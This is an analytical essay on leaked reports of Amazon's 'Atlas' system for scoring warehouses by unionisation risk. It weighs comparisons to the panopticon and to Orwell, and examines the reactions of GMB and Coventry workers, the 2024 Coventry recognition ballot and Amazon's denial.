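According to Rosenblum, Amazon's union specialists concentrate on Tiers 1 and 2, so a union that follows the map will go where they are looking. A quiet campaign in a Tier 4 warehouse might get further before Amazon noticed. Amazon also knows that the list is public and can prepare for organisers.

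The labour score also leaves out leverage, which matters a lot to Fong's research project. A sorting centre full of furious workers may be worth less to a union than an air hub where workers are mildly annoyed, if Amazon can route around the sorting centre. Two of Amazon's air hubs, its main North American one and KSBD in San Bernardino, are in Tier 1, but they got there because workers were organising. A union would need to combine Amazon's ratings with its own knowledge of which buildings are essential to the network.

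### DJT6 and the problem of hindsight

Workers at DJT6 in Riverside were complaining about stow and pick rates, the speeds at which they have to shelve goods and retrieve them for orders. The site scored 223, the lowest in Tier 2, and has had three walkouts since, which makes Press's idea look more promising there than at any other site.

The strength of the match as evidence depends on how Press found it. If Press looked up the lowest score first and then checked what happened at that site, the match is a fair test with a single result. Suppose, for illustration, that Tier 2 had 20 sites and five of them later had a walkout. A score with no predictive value would still rank one of those five lowest a quarter of the time, so the match would favour the model only slightly.

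The other way is to start from a warehouse known for its walkouts and then look up its score. This gives much weaker evidence, because with a long list of sites and several columns of data, something striking will usually turn up next to a warehouse that later made the news. Press doesn't say which came first. The lowest score is at least a natural thing to check, and a sceptic might well have named it in advance, unlike the New Jersey warehouse with the argument about music.

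Even a real success might owe little to the modelling. KSBD, which had its own walkout in July 2024, is close to Riverside, and Atlas counts nearby union activity. A local organiser who knew about KSBD and had heard complaints about work rates could have picked DJT6 without the model. Atlas's hundreds of data points are worth using only if they produce better predictions than that organiser could make.

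The publicity probably didn't cause the latest walkout, which came twelve days before Fong's article and two weeks before Press named the site. That counts in the model's favour, but later tests won't have this advantage. If organisers take Press's advice and go to the Tier 2 warehouses, some of those warehouses will have walkouts because they were on the list, and Atlas will look better at forecasting than it is.

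### The quiet from American unions

The early American reaction to Atlas came from writers and researchers. As of early December 2026, the Teamsters, the Amazon Labor Union (which won the 2022 vote at JFK8 and is now a Teamsters local) and the workers' groups at the American sites on the list do not appear to have commented publicly.

On 5 October, the Teamsters (2026) announced that more than 500 drivers at two sites in Torrance, California, had joined the union and were demanding recognition. A day later, the union publicised a letter to New York State's labour department in *Coalition Demands New York Department of Labor Investigate Amazon Safety Violations* (2026). *Teamsters Rally at Atwater Amazon Facility* (2026), a local news report, covers a Cyber Monday protest in Los Angeles over union recognition and working conditions.

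The Amazon Labor Union had attacked Amazon's surveillance before the Atlas reports came out. *The Labor Force*, a fundraising page that was online by April 2026, describes workers "tracked, timed, monitored, and disciplined by algorithm" through cameras, quotas and automated write-ups. It objects to the monitoring of individual workers, who can lose their jobs over it. A score for the whole building may seem minor by comparison, which could be one reason for the silence about Atlas. Another possible reason is that a union planning to use Amazon's list would not want to reveal its plan.

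## The panopticon comparison in Truthout and Socialist Project

Jonathan Rosenblum compared the Amazon warehouse to a panopticon in an article for Truthout. Socialist Project, The Real News Network and Resilience reprinted the article. The comparison is Rosenblum's own argument rather than a position of Socialist Project, which is a Canadian political group. The Creative Commons licence noted on The Real News Network's copy helps explain why the article spread so easily, because it lets non-commercial sites republish the article if they credit it and leave the text unchanged.

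Rosenblum had 42 years of labour organising experience when he became a visiting scholar at Fong's research centre, the Center for Work and Democracy, in 2025, according to the centre's profile, *Jonathan Rosenblum*. He directed the first successful Fight for $15 campaign in the United States, at SeaTac Airport in Washington State. Resilience's profile, also titled *Jonathan Rosenblum*, describes him as the centre's activist in residence and a part-time Amazon delivery driver.

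In June 2026 he, Fong and Michael McQuarrie published *Renewing Labor and Winning at Amazon*, a report on how unions could beat the company. Two of the main accounts of the Amazon file therefore come from co-authors who want the same outcome, and their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected writers would be. However, they describe Tier 1 differently, which suggests that each of them read the file for himself.

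### Rosenblum's argument

He writes that the panopticon has become real and "it's the Amazon warehouse". He says workers who have lived through an anti-union campaign already know about overbearing managers, but Atlas takes the spying "to an entirely new level" because Amazon feeds so much information into it. He compares its forecasts to the work of the "precrime" police in *Minority Report*, a 2002 film in which officers arrest people for murders they haven't committed yet. He thinks Amazon probably values Atlas mainly for its predictions.

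Other writers had used the prison comparison five years earlier. In June 2021 UNI Global Union, an international federation of service workers' unions, published *The Amazon Panopticon*, a guide by Delfanti, Radovac and Walker that covered Amazon's scanners, cameras, delivery apps and union forecasting.

That guide also gives a reason to doubt the claim of an "entirely new level". It describes a system, exposed by leaks in 2020, that scored each store at Whole Foods, Amazon's grocery chain, for its risk of unionisation. *Surveillance, Spacing, Screaming and Scabbing* (Reiber, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists staff turnover, calls to human resources and recorded safety violations among the data. Delfanti and colleagues also list survey answers, poverty in the surrounding area and an index of the staff's racial and ethnic diversity.

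Amazon had the basic design of Atlas at least four years before the 2024 spreadsheets, though the keyword searches and the monthly comparison may be new. Rosenblum's list of Atlas inputs includes nothing like the older system's diversity index, so the older system looks more intrusive in that respect.

### What Bentham designed and Foucault made of it

Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher, described the panopticon in a series of letters in 1787. Prisoners live in cells around the edge of a circular building, and an inspector sits behind blinds in a lodge at the centre. He can look into any cell but not all of them at once, and he doesn't need to because the prisoners can't tell where he is looking. Bentham proposed the same plan for factories, hospitals and schools. He got the idea from his brother Samuel, who wanted to supervise workmen on an estate in the Russian Empire, so supervising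 a warehouse is fairly close to the plan's original purpose.

The French philosopher Michel Foucault made the panopticon famous in *Discipline and Punish* (1975). He wrote that Bentham's principle was that power should be "visible and unverifiable". The prisoner can always see the tower but never knows whether anyone is watching from it. People in that position begin to supervise themselves, even when no one is watching.

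Foucault also emphasised the walls between the cells, which stop inmates from plotting together. If the inmates are workers, he wrote, there are "no coalitions", an old term for workers organising against an employer.

### A tower that workers couldn't see

Foucault wrote that power in the panopticon had to be visible and unverifiable, and Atlas meets only the second condition. Workers couldn't verify what Amazon did with their comments, but they couldn't see the system either. In 2024, a picker in Rock Tavern was unlikely to refuse a union card because of a labour score they had never heard of.

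Atlas differs from a panopticon because it depends on workers not feeling watched. Bentham wanted prisoners to feel watched so that they would behave. Amazon wants workers to post on an internal message board that the scanners are broken and the process assistant has favourites, and people who feel watched tend to keep such complaints to themselves. An informer in the canteen would be a closer comparison, since an informer is useful only while everybody else talks freely.

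The secrecy was never complete. The press had reported on the Whole Foods scores in 2020, and The Logic described the warehouse tiers in June 2026. Delfanti and colleagues report that many workers also feared Amazon was using Connections, its daily question programme, to watch them. The answers, which Amazon said in 2020 numbered more than half a million a day, are supposedly confidential, but workers log in before giving them. A well-read organiser could have guessed that something like Atlas existed, though most workers answering the daily question presumably had not.

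Another problem with the panopticon comparison is that a prisoner can stay out of trouble by behaving well, while a warehouse worker has little control over a score that also depends on heat, turnover and nearby strikes. Reiber and colleagues call this a problem of collective privacy. Workers who keep their messages secret, or who have never complained, may still get a visit from the Rapid Response Team if their employer makes its predictions about the whole group.

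### The scanner and the camera

The comparison works much better for the tracking that workers can see. In most fulfilment centres, workers log in to a handheld scanner or workstation that assigns tasks and records how fast they complete them. Amazon's software also counts "time off task", including trips to the bathroom. An Italian worker told Delfanti that a supervisor sees each person's work as a line on a screen, with gaps for breaks. Fairwork (2025), a research project based at Oxford, describes an algorithm that sets British warehouse workers a pace target, which they call the "rate".

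In Truthout's *Amazon Is Using AI to Disempower Workers*, published in June 2026, Rosenblum describes cameras in his own van that check whether he stops fully at stop signs, where his eyes are pointing and whether he yawns. At the end of each shift he gets a readout comparing his deliveries with the times Amazon prescribes.

An American driver quoted in the UNI guide described staring at the delivery app and "thinking someone at Amazon is constantly watching me drive". This is close to Foucault's definition of the panopticon. The van cameras Amazon announced in 2021 had no live view, so a driver could feel watched when nobody was able to watch.

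Workers had also compared their workplace to a prison before they could have read about Atlas, as in The Guardian's *You feel like you're in prison* (2024). Rosenblum's June article quotes another worker who felt they were "coming into prison". He took the quotation from an academic report on the "militarization" of Amazon's personnel management, probably *The Militarization of Employment Relations* (2025), which draws on accounts by Black workers at the Bessemer warehouse in Alabama.

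Even here the comparison is imperfect, because Bentham's inspector couldn't watch everyone at once and relied on bluff, whereas a scanner records every item. Workers know that the record exists, but not whether a manager will look at it. Some workers say that Amazon has fired people automatically, with a message on the scanner, which would mean that no manager has to look at the record.

Truthout's summary at the top of the September article conflates the two kinds of monitoring with its statement that the documents show Amazon "tracking workers' every move". Rosenblum's own list of Atlas inputs, however, does not include scan rates or time off task. Complaints about the pace of work can reach Atlas, as they did at DJT6 in Riverside, but no one has reported that Atlas receives data on the pace itself.

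### What changes now that workers know

Atlas lacked the panopticon's visible tower, which reminds prisoners that they may be watched, but publication may have had a similar effect. Someone who has just read that Amazon searches the feedback board for keywords may well hesitate to post there. Novara Media quotes GMB, the British union, as saying that workers should be "free of the fear of excessive surveillance".

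Nobody has measured whether the alleged monitoring deters workers. If it does, the effect will probably appear in what they tell Amazon well before it affects whether they join a union. One American worker in the UNI guide was "stunned" that 18 percent of colleagues had failed to give a positive answer to a loaded survey question, because "it's not like they don't know who you are". More workers may now reason that way, which would make Amazon's forecasts less accurate because frightened and contented workers would make similar comments.

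The fear may also be weaker than it seems, because a bad labour score applies to a whole building rather than to individual workers. No published account describes Amazon disciplining someone over a site's score. A worker who wants the restrooms fixed might even prefer a low score if it gets a manager's attention. But if Amazon's "deep dive" into a discussion narrows to twelve people on a night shift, it would be reasonable for them to worry.

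Publicity can also encourage organising, as Press hoped the list of troubled warehouses would. The two effects could easily occur in the same place, with workers grumbling less on Amazon's own message board and more in a private group chat.

### Precrime

The comparison with *Minority Report* concerns prediction, so it doesn't depend on what workers knew. In the film, three psychics foresee a murder and name the future killer. The police work out where it will happen and arrest that person first. Atlas, by contrast, gives a risk level for a building with hundreds of people in it. Amazon does note "internal activists" at some sites, but these notes record organising that managers have already detected.

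Delfanti and colleagues went further than Rosenblum and concluded that Amazon predicts which individual workers are likely to organise, though their evidence for prediction is about stores.

The comparison is too favourable to Amazon in one respect. The police in the film are trying to prevent murder, whereas signing a union card is legal. If Amazon uses a forecast to stop people from organising, it is preventing them from exercising a right.

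Prediction alone doesn't establish that, because a company can use a forecast in many ways. The 2020 leaks included a request for money and staff for mapping software called SPOC, and about half of the data sets it mentioned concerned unions. In Rutgers School of Management and Labor Relations' *Leaked confidential Amazon memo reveals new software to track unions*, a former Amazon personnel manager says that the tool could factor in nearby unions' finances and success rates, but that it could also help Amazon reroute orders during a severe storm so that warehouse workers could stay at home.

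The word "precrime" would be justified if Amazon had acted against organising because of a forecast, before anybody had started, but no such case has yet been shown for Atlas. Reiber and colleagues suggest that Amazon could speed up hiring and firing so that organisers never build a base, or improve conditions temporarily and withdraw the improvements once the risk has passed, but they give no example of either. EPIC's *Who's Got the Power?*, a white paper written with the National Institute for Workers' Rights, counts predictive analytics among the tools of what it calls "algorithmic unionbusting", so the worry extends well beyond Amazon.

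The film's title suggests a better criticism. The psychics sometimes disagree, and the authorities hide the dissenting visions, called minority reports, because they would undermine confidence in the arrests. The equivalent for Atlas would be a list of warehouses that scored badly but had no union organising. Amazon could compile such a list quickly, but no outsider has seen one.

### Does monitoring suppress organising?

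Rosenblum's comparisons matter mostly if surveillance makes workers less likely to organise. Two recent studies are closely related to this question, but both show more about what employers do than about how well it works.

Reiber and colleagues presented theirs at CHI, a leading conference on how people use computers, in April 2026. They collected 142 documents on three American union campaigns: 58 on Amazon, 54 on Starbucks and 30 on Boston University, where graduate workers were organising. The documents included news reports, leaks, academic work, organisers' own accounts and legal files. The researchers searched them for uses of technology against unions and found four that recurred in all three campaigns:

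- **Surveillance** covers both watching individuals and predicting where a union drive will start.
- **Spacing** means keeping workers apart or discouraging them from talking.
- **Screaming** is their name for a flood of anti-union messages through apps, emails and screens.
- **Scabbing** means using technology to replace striking workers, for example by rerouting orders to another warehouse.

The researchers counted 16 instances of surveillance at Amazon, more than of any other tactic. The counts reflect what people wrote about, so they don't show which tactic Amazon uses most or which does the most damage. The researchers chose campaigns in which technology was already known to have played a large part and deliberately left out employers' statements. The first author had also helped to organise the Boston University campaign. Because of these limitations, all of which the researchers disclose,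 the study is a poor guide to how common or effective the methods are, though it catalogues them well.

The three campaigns also suggest that surveillance does not always keep unions out. Starbucks's media relations department tracked likes, shares and comments on union posts, but workers still unionised about 550 stores. Graduate workers at Boston University went on strike while the university required them to confirm their work online each week to be paid. Amazon workers in Bessemer rejected a union by 1,798 votes to 738 in 2021, but workers at JFK8 voted for one a year later.

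Starbucks electronically monitored the work itself much less than Amazon did, which may have helped the union. But a vote is also far easier to win in a coffee shop than in a warehouse with thousands of workers, so the contrast is weak evidence that lighter monitoring made a difference.

*Weaponizing the Workplace* (Wiggin, 2025), published in the journal *Socius*, is the study most directly relevant to Amazon. It is a case study of the company's campaign against the union in Bessemer. Wiggin asked how "algorithmic management", the use of software and devices to direct and discipline workers, affects an employer's ability to respond to a union drive.

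Boguslaw (2025), reporting on the study for The American Prospect, describes two main tactics. Amazon used its ordinary work devices to send anti-union messages and ask questions that workers believed were meant to gauge support for the union. At compulsory anti-union meetings, staff scanned the workers present to check their efficiency and disciplinary records. This is as close to Bentham's panopticon as anything in the literature on Amazon, because workers are meant to notice the scan.

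Wiggin calls the other tactic "algorithmic slack-cutting". Amazon quickly made working conditions more humane during the drive so that people would feel better about their jobs. According to Reiber and colleagues, an automated system had turned down workers' requests for accommodations they needed, and the company later switched to human reviewers.

This second finding is a problem for the panopticon comparison. If close monitoring were enough to keep workers quiet, we would expect Amazon to have tightened it when the union arrived. Amazon seems to have intimidated workers in meetings but eased up elsewhere, perhaps because harsh management was one reason they wanted a union. Atlas would suit the second approach well, since Amazon could use it to decide which complaints to deal with first.

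Wiggin told Boguslaw that researchers already knew employers could generate "real-time unionization risk maps", and that the new finding was how managers turned everyday software into a weapon. Atlas falls into the same category as those maps. A single case study can't show how workers at Bessemer would have voted if they had received no messages on the devices.

There is some evidence for Foucault's other concern, the isolation created by the walls between the cells. 404 Media's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Isolate Workers and Hinder Union Organizing, New Report Finds* reports that workers at robotic warehouses in Britain told Fairwork's researchers they felt more isolated, and that the project concluded this made organising harder. Isolation does not guarantee that Amazon will avoid strikes, however, since workers at EMA4, the robotic warehouse in Sutton Coldfield, had already been on strike.

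### What Rosenblum wants unions to do

Rosenblum set out his strategy in the June article, almost four months before he wrote about Atlas. He wants American unions to spend at least $100 million a year on organising Amazon for at least a decade, up from about $10 million now. That comes to $1 billion over ten years, or just under 3 percent of the roughly $35 billion in assets he says the labour movement holds.

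Much of the money would pay for organisers inside and outside the warehouses, working across whole regions at once. Amazon can reroute packages around a single striking site, so he wants strikes large enough to disrupt its supply chain. He singles out two regions, the Northeast and greater Los Angeles together with the Inland Empire, the warehouse district to its east. He also proposes ballot initiatives on a $30 minimum wage, safety standards and a tax on robots.

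Amazon's 2024 list overlaps with his map. San Bernardino and Riverside are both in the Inland Empire, and Staten Island and Rock Tavern are both in New York. The Teamsters were already organising in both regions, which partly explains the overlap.

Atlas would probably detect a regional campaign early, since it treats a union drive at one warehouse as a sign of risk at nearby ones. Amazon would find it harder to respond. It marked four sites for the Rapid Response Team in 2024, and if a campaign reached forty warehouses in the same month, Amazon would have accurate warnings about many sites but too few people to send to them.

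## GMB, Coventry workers and the "Orwellian" charge

In Britain, most of the reaction to Atlas came through GMB, a general union that has been trying to organise Amazon's warehouse workers for years. GMB read the documents as a campaigner against Amazon. Its *The Campaign So Far* lists a February 2020 call for a parliamentary inquiry into working conditions at the company. That November, the union projected the words "make Amazon pay" onto Amazon's London headquarters.

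GMB responded to Atlas with a statement called "Urgent questions for Amazon", accusing the company of using "Orwellian" AI tools to spy on workers. Rachel Fagan, a GMB organiser, said that if Amazon was using "Atlas or similar AI-fuelled systems in the UK", the British public deserved to know. Novara Media quoted both remarks on 19 October 2026, but GMB had probably published them by 8 October, when TechRadar used "Orwellian" in a headline.

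GMB condemned the system while asking whether Amazon used it in Britain at all, which was somewhat inconsistent. Perhaps the union had read Rosenblum's article of 30 September but had not yet found the English warehouses in the spreadsheets. By 16 October Fagan had dropped the "if" and told Breese it was "quite clear from these documents" that Amazon was monitoring the two English sites for union activity.

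On its *amazon noticeboard*, a web page for Amazon staff, GMB had told workers that they have a legal right to know what information the company holds on them, and had asked them to fill in a survey that would help the union obtain it. This would probably have missed Atlas, because a labour score applies to a building, and a worker could receive a complete personal file without learning that the score existed.

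Fagan's words "or similar" were also sensible because Amazon could truthfully say it had retired Atlas and still be doing the same thing under a new name. Funda Ustek Spilda, who led Fairwork's research on Amazon's British warehouses, argues that people should look at the whole infrastructure AI is changing, not only at specific tools.

### The two English entries

The spreadsheets contain part of the answer to GMB's question. In 2024 Amazon put two English warehouses in Tier 1: BHX4, near Coventry, because of an active organising campaign, and EMA4, in Sutton Coldfield, because of previous strike action.

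The second entry is probably correct, even though the famous Amazon strikes in Britain were at Coventry. Wolves TUC's *GMB organising at Amazon*, a page kept by a local trade union body in Wolverhampton, reports that workers also went on strike at Amazon's new £500 million site in Birmingham, and lists 27 and 28 March 2024 as strike dates there. Breese gives the same price for EMA4, and Sutton Coldfield is part of Birmingham.

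That page also helps to date the spreadsheet. The Birmingham site had opened only the previous October, so the strike Amazon recorded there must have been recent. If the March strike was the first there, Amazon wrote the entry in the spring of 2024 or later.

Coventry workers had been on strike for about thirty days by that spring, far more than anyone at Sutton Coldfield, yet Amazon recorded the organising campaign as the reason. Amazon may have recorded whatever worried it most at each site. A union close to winning recognition, the British equivalent of certification, would worry an employer more than another two-day strike.

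Fagan was right that Amazon tracked union activity at both places, but these two entries are weak evidence of spying. GMB announced its strikes in press releases, and British law requires unions to notify employers before striking. The more intrusive inputs, such as the keyword searches of staff comments, presumably covered the English sites too, but nobody has published what Amazon found there.

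GMB's question is still partly open. Amazon rated British warehouses, but we don't know whether British managers saw the ratings or acted on them, since an analyst in another country could have compiled both rows. We also don't know how many other British sites have a score. GMB already knew about the two in Tier 1, and would be much more interested in a Tier 2 warehouse where it had hardly any members.

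### How "Orwellian" travelled

The headline of Collins's TechRadar article of 8 October describes Amazon as "accused" of deploying an "Orwellian" surveillance system, with quotation marks showing that "Orwellian" is someone else's word. But the headline also places the system "at sites in Canada, the UK, and around the world", without GMB's "if". The article's one-line description doesn't mention an accusation and states as fact that Amazon "used an AI algorithm to collect data from workers around the world". This also reverses the process, since the reported AI analyses text that Amazon has already collected.

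The headline opens with another quotation, "This is a shocking revelation", which is unattributed. It most likely came from someone at GMB, as "Orwellian" did. The phrase is not among the remarks by Fagan or Hylton, the Coventry worker, that openDemocracy and Novara Media published, and it seems at odds with Fagan's comment to Breese that "everyone knows that Amazon is heavy on surveillance". The news was also less surprising because the press had reported on a similar scoring system at Whole Foods six years earlier.

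"Orwellian" refers to George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949), in which a totalitarian state watches people through screens in their homes and punishes them for disloyal thoughts. The factual claim is that Amazon gathers what workers say, along with a lot of other data, and uses it to estimate where they might organise. Calling this "Orwellian" adds the judgement that Amazon's aim is control and that its interest extends to what people think.

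The part about thoughts is fairer than it sounds, because much of Atlas concerns how workers feel about what they do, which a scanner doesn't record. Breese's article includes a photograph of a survey screen at an American site that asks how far the worker agrees with the statement "I am optimistic about the future of AI at Amazon." This is an odd question to ask warehouse workers, but many large companies ask their staff similar ones, and it would be harmless if the answers were not used to forecast union activity.

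The comparison fails mainly because Atlas rates buildings, not individual workers, and nobody has reported that Amazon punished anyone over a rating. Orwell's state watches a particular man and then arrests him. Amazon is also a company, not a government, so its workers can quit, join GMB, or complain to a newspaper under their own names, as Hylton did. Quitting is hard for someone who needs the wages, but Orwell's characters don't have that option.

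People also call something Orwellian when its official name hides what it is, and that sense fits Amazon rather well. "Labor Continuity Score" is a soothing name for a measure of union risk, and Amazon searches a message board with the warm name "Voice of the Associate" for signs of unrest. Novara Media noticed that the manager training includes advice on listening to workers' concerns without "over-sympathising". GMB's complaint was about spying, and it doesn't seem to have meant the word in this sense.

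*Amazon Accused of Using AI to Predict Which Warehouses May Unionise* (IBTimes UK, 21 October 2026) described an "AI-assisted system" and "warehouse-level risk scoring". These terms are duller than GMB's "Orwellian", but they tell readers what Amazon is alleged to score, which readers could then check. "Orwellian" got the story into a technology magazine, but it is more likely to make readers imagine someone watching individual workers. Amazon can answer that charge more easily, because it can deny it without saying much about Atlas.

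### Garfield Hylton's objection

Garfield Hylton, 62, receives goods at Amazon's Coventry warehouse and sends them on to the company's other sites. He had long known that Amazon logs every item he scans and every pause in between. Shortly before speaking to Breese, he learned from his union, GMB, that the company also seemed to be searching staff comments and social media for signs of dissent.

His objection was about democracy more than privacy. "Workers should be allowed to decide if they wish to choose to unionise," he said, adding that an employer that monitors them is "undermining a process deliberately and willfully". He also thought the data gave Amazon a huge advantage, because workers can defend themselves only with their own experience.

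Few people would openly dispute that the choice belongs to workers, but it is harder to show that monitoring undermines that choice. Political parties canvass before elections, and few people think this takes the decision away from voters. Unions canvass too, and GMB has a list of its Coventry members by name, while Amazon says it does not track who belongs to a union. One could argue that Amazon was only trying to find out what GMB already knew.

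Unlike a political party, Amazon employs the voters, sets their shifts and can decide who joins the electorate. A forecast is much more powerful when its owner can hire a thousand new voters. Hylton's argument is therefore good wherever Amazon uses what it learns to change the result. It is weaker if Amazon only reads the comments and fixes the heating, although Hylton might reply that the company shouldn't keep a union forecast for that purpose.

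Monitoring could also undermine the choice by frightening people, but Atlas can't have frightened Hylton before the autumn of 2026, because he didn't know about it. As for "deliberately", Amazon certainly meant to watch for organising. That doesn't settle whether it meant to override what workers wanted, which people at Coventry had been arguing about for years.

### Strikes and a ballot at Coventry

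On 25 January 2023, 178 GMB members walked out at Coventry, the first strike by Amazon workers in Britain. They had rejected a pay rise of 50p an hour and wanted £15 an hour. GMB complained that their pay would be only 8p above the legal minimum that April.

The strikes grew quickly. By mid-March more than 350 people had joined, and GMB reported that its membership at the site had risen from 60 to 600. Pay was the main issue, but *mps are dissatisfied over the failure of amazon to be proactive*, a London Loves Business article from the twelfth day of strikes, also lists "regular disrespect and surveillance by management" among the reasons for striking. Surveillance was therefore a grievance at Coventry more than three years before workers there heard of Atlas.

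In November 2022, before the strikes began, Brian Palmer, one of Amazon's policy chiefs, told a committee of MPs several times that surveillance of workers was not the "primary focus" of the company's monitoring systems. According to GMB (2022), the committee's chair, Darren Jones, then asked about an older constituent who had lost a job at Amazon after "the system said he wasn't being productive enough". A system can lead to someone losing their job even if surveillance is not its primary focus, so workers who remembered that exchange had some reason to be unimpressed when Amazon said in 2026 that the purpose of Atlas was to support them.

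GMB withdrew its first application for recognition at Coventry before it got to a vote. It blamed Amazon for bringing in more than a thousand new staff, which made the legal threshold harder to reach. It applied again, and in 2024 the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that handles recognition disputes, allowed a ballot. The committee had concluded that a majority of the workers would probably favour recognition.

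GMB lost the July 2024 ballot by 28 votes. About 2,600 of the more than 3,000 people eligible voted. Breese says the ballot took place six months after the first strike, but it took place eighteen months after.

Of the 2,600 votes, roughly 1,286 were for the union and 1,314 against, a margin of 28. If fifteen of the people who voted against the union had voted for it instead, GMB would have become the first recognised union at Amazon anywhere in Europe. Almost any complaint about the campaign therefore matters, because a single improper act by Amazon would have changed the outcome if it moved one voter in a hundred from yes to no.

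A few months before the vote, the Central Arbitration Committee had expected a majority for the union. It may have been wrong, since it was estimating support on the balance of probabilities, and a 50.5 percent vote against is not far from its estimate. The workforce may have changed, because warehouses constantly lose and hire people. Or Amazon's campaign may have persuaded some workers, fairly or unfairly. The count is consistent with all of these explanations.

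### The "dirty tricks"

GMB and Foxglove, a non-profit that brings legal cases about technology, accuse Amazon of swinging the ballot with "dirty tricks". The accusation predates GMB's loss. GMB had been making it since its first application failed, and Rosa Curling, Foxglove's director, predicted before the vote that Amazon would "pull every dirty trick in the book".

*Amazon workers in coventry* (Redman, 2026), an article in the University of Warwick's student newspaper, summarises the Guardian's reporting that Amazon hired large numbers of new staff, held anti-union meetings, and gave out leaflets with QR codes. Workers who scanned a code got a ready-made email resigning from the union.

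The hiring is the most serious of these. Suppose 1,000 of the new staff voted and split 486 to 514. If everyone else tied, those votes alone would produce a margin of 28. The new staff would only have needed to be very slightly less keen on GMB than their colleagues, not hostile to it. But GMB was complaining about a thousand new staff well before the ballot, when it withdrew its first application. By July 2024 many of them had probably left, and some may have joined the union.

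GMB's accusation closely resembles the case of YVR2, the warehouse near Vancouver where the British Columbia Labour Relations Board found that Amazon had hired unnecessary workers to dilute support for Unifor. That finding makes the accusation more believable, since it concerns the same company in the same period, but doesn't prove it. The Canadian board had messages between managers who were looking for extra goods to justify fifty hires. Nobody has published similar evidence for Coventry, and a growing warehouse also hires people because it has more work.

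The QR codes are easier to judge because the dispute is more about whether the conduct was acceptable than about what happened. An employer that offers a quick way to leave the union but no equally quick way to join is doing more than simplifying paperwork, though it might say it was only helping workers exercise their right to leave. A worker who gets the leaflet from a manager may also wonder who will find out whether they used the code.

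GMB took Amazon to court, alleging "widespread attempts to coerce staff" into cancelling their union membership. GMB's *Amazon faces legal challenge over workers' rights revelations* describes an inducement claim, in which workers bring a case against their employer for encouraging them to give up their union rights. No ruling on the claim appears to have been published, so the allegations about Coventry remain allegations, unlike those about Delta. The vote stood, and GMB still has no recognition at Coventry.

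In a hearing transcript published by the UK Parliament, the chair of a committee asked Jennifer Kearney, of Amazon, whether the company "basically" hated trade unions. Kearney said that Amazon preferred to work directly with its employees and that this had served it well for 25 years in Britain. That preference is lawful and would explain the meetings, but it explains the resignation emails less well, because a worker can belong to GMB and still talk to a manager.

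### Does Amazon use Atlas to outmanoeuvre organisers?

Fagan's boldest claim was that Amazon is using the technology "to essentially outwit or manoeuvre workers" who want to organise. She was alleging that Amazon uses what it learns from Atlas to beat the union, which goes further than saying that it monitors union activity.

The documents give her some support, because Amazon lists staffing decisions among the uses of the ratings and marked four sites as justifying a visit from the Rapid Response Team. Amazon therefore presumably intends to use the forecasts. As Press and Fong have noted, the documents don't show what Amazon's staff then did at any site.

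Events at Coventry are weak evidence on whether Atlas monitors union organising. GMB had been on strike there since January 2023, with rallies and picket lines outside the gate. Amazon could have used all the tactics GMB complains about, from the hiring to the QR codes, knowing only what the local press had reported. The ballot campaign might well have gone the same way if Amazon had never built Atlas.

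The British warehouses where GMB was just getting started would be a better test of Fagan's claim. In April 2023 the union was balloting for strikes at five sites besides Coventry. If Amazon had marked those five as risky and sent people there before GMB announced anything, the claim would be hard to dispute. If their scores got worse only after the ballots became public, Amazon was mostly using Atlas to keep records. Amazon could settle this by releasing a few old spreadsheets, and GMB would do well to add a request for them to its urgent questions.

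Fagan also said that, compared with Amazon's usual surveillance, "this becomes more personal". In one way the opposite is true, because the scanners follow a named worker all day and Atlas does not. She may have meant that a worker's complaint about their manager is more personal than their picking speed, even when Amazon combines it with many others. Many people would agree, though it depends on whether they mind more about being identified or about Amazon knowing what they think.

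### What other workers think

Hylton appears to be the only British Amazon worker whose reaction to Atlas the press has reported. He is a GMB member who heard about the system from GMB, so his reaction is not a good guide to what the other 3,000 or so people at Coventry think. Nobody seems to have quoted a worker at Sutton Coldfield.

The ballot is the best evidence that opinion at Coventry was divided. About 1,300 people voted in secret against the union. Some may have been content with Amazon, some may have distrusted GMB, and some may have believed what they heard in the meetings. A worker who voted no might be indifferent to Atlas, or even approve of it if it gets complaints to someone who can act on them. Another might dislike both unions and having their comments searched.

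Redman's article shows some of the range of views just before the Atlas story began. It describes a public meeting in Coventry in the summer of 2026, organised by the city's trades council and attended by trade unionists, Amazon workers and other residents. The visiting speakers were Jonathan Rosenblum, who wrote the Truthout article a couple of months later, and Galen Zavala Sherby, who works at an Amazon delivery station in the United States. Zavala Sherby told Redman that Amazon's workplaces were like a panopticon, because workers can't tell when anyone is watching. The prison comparison that Rosenblum later used for Atlas had thus already come up in Coventry, applied to cameras and "time off task".

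The two visitors differed in emphasis. Sherby talked about the constant threat of punishment, which makes organising harder because people are afraid to speak up. Rosenblum agreed that there was "a certain amount of fear" but thought resistance was growing because workers were also "increasingly pissed off". Coventry's history fits Rosenblum's view better. Workers there were already complaining about surveillance in 2023, the year GMB's membership at the site grew tenfold.

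The audience was less united than the speakers. One older man said that unions had failed the working class and now represented corporate elites, and that only workers organising for themselves could take on a company like Amazon. He would presumably dislike Atlas as much as GMB does, but would not see GMB as the answer to it. Another saw the defeat at Coventry as part of a long decline dating back to the miners' strike of 1984 and 1985. GMB is more optimistic. Its *Amazon's reputation 'on the floor' on Black Friday* (2025) quotes senior organiser Amanda Gearing as saying that Amazon staff were joining a union "in their droves", but gives no figures.

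A young Amazon worker at the meeting said she had not supported the strikes at first, but changed her mind after talking to her co-workers about the difficulties they were having. Atlas would have had trouble predicting this, because none of its reported inputs capture a conversation between two people on a break. It would have detected her support only later, if she posted a complaint or a manager noticed her on the picket line.

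## Amazon's denial and how far it answers the charges

Amazon did not respond when Rosenblum asked about Atlas for his Truthout article of 30 September 2026. It did reply to Breese, whose openDemocracy article came out about two weeks later. That reply appears to be Amazon's only public statement about the system, and as of early December the company doesn't seem to have added to or changed it. Amazon's comments to The Logic in June were about manager training and what employers may legally tell their staff.

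The spokesperson denied that Atlas is "individual employee monitoring or surveillance" and told Breese: "This is site/building level activity only." The spokesperson said Amazon does not "track" what individual employees think, which groups they support or whether they belong to a union, nor does it track "personal data". The spokesperson also denied that Atlas is a tool for monitoring dissent, saying it shows Amazon "where associates need more support" and helps the company deal with the issues they raise.

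Novara Media took its quotations from openDemocracy but described the denial more broadly, writing that Amazon denied using Atlas "to counter union activity". Breese's paraphrase mentions only monitoring dissent, which Amazon could deny without also denying that it used Atlas against unions. Breese's wording is the safer guide to what Amazon denied, since the spokesperson was replying to openDemocracy.

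Both outlets also write that Amazon "refuted" the description of Atlas as surveillance of individuals. "Denied" would be more accurate, because "refute" strictly means to prove something wrong and the spokesperson offered no evidence.

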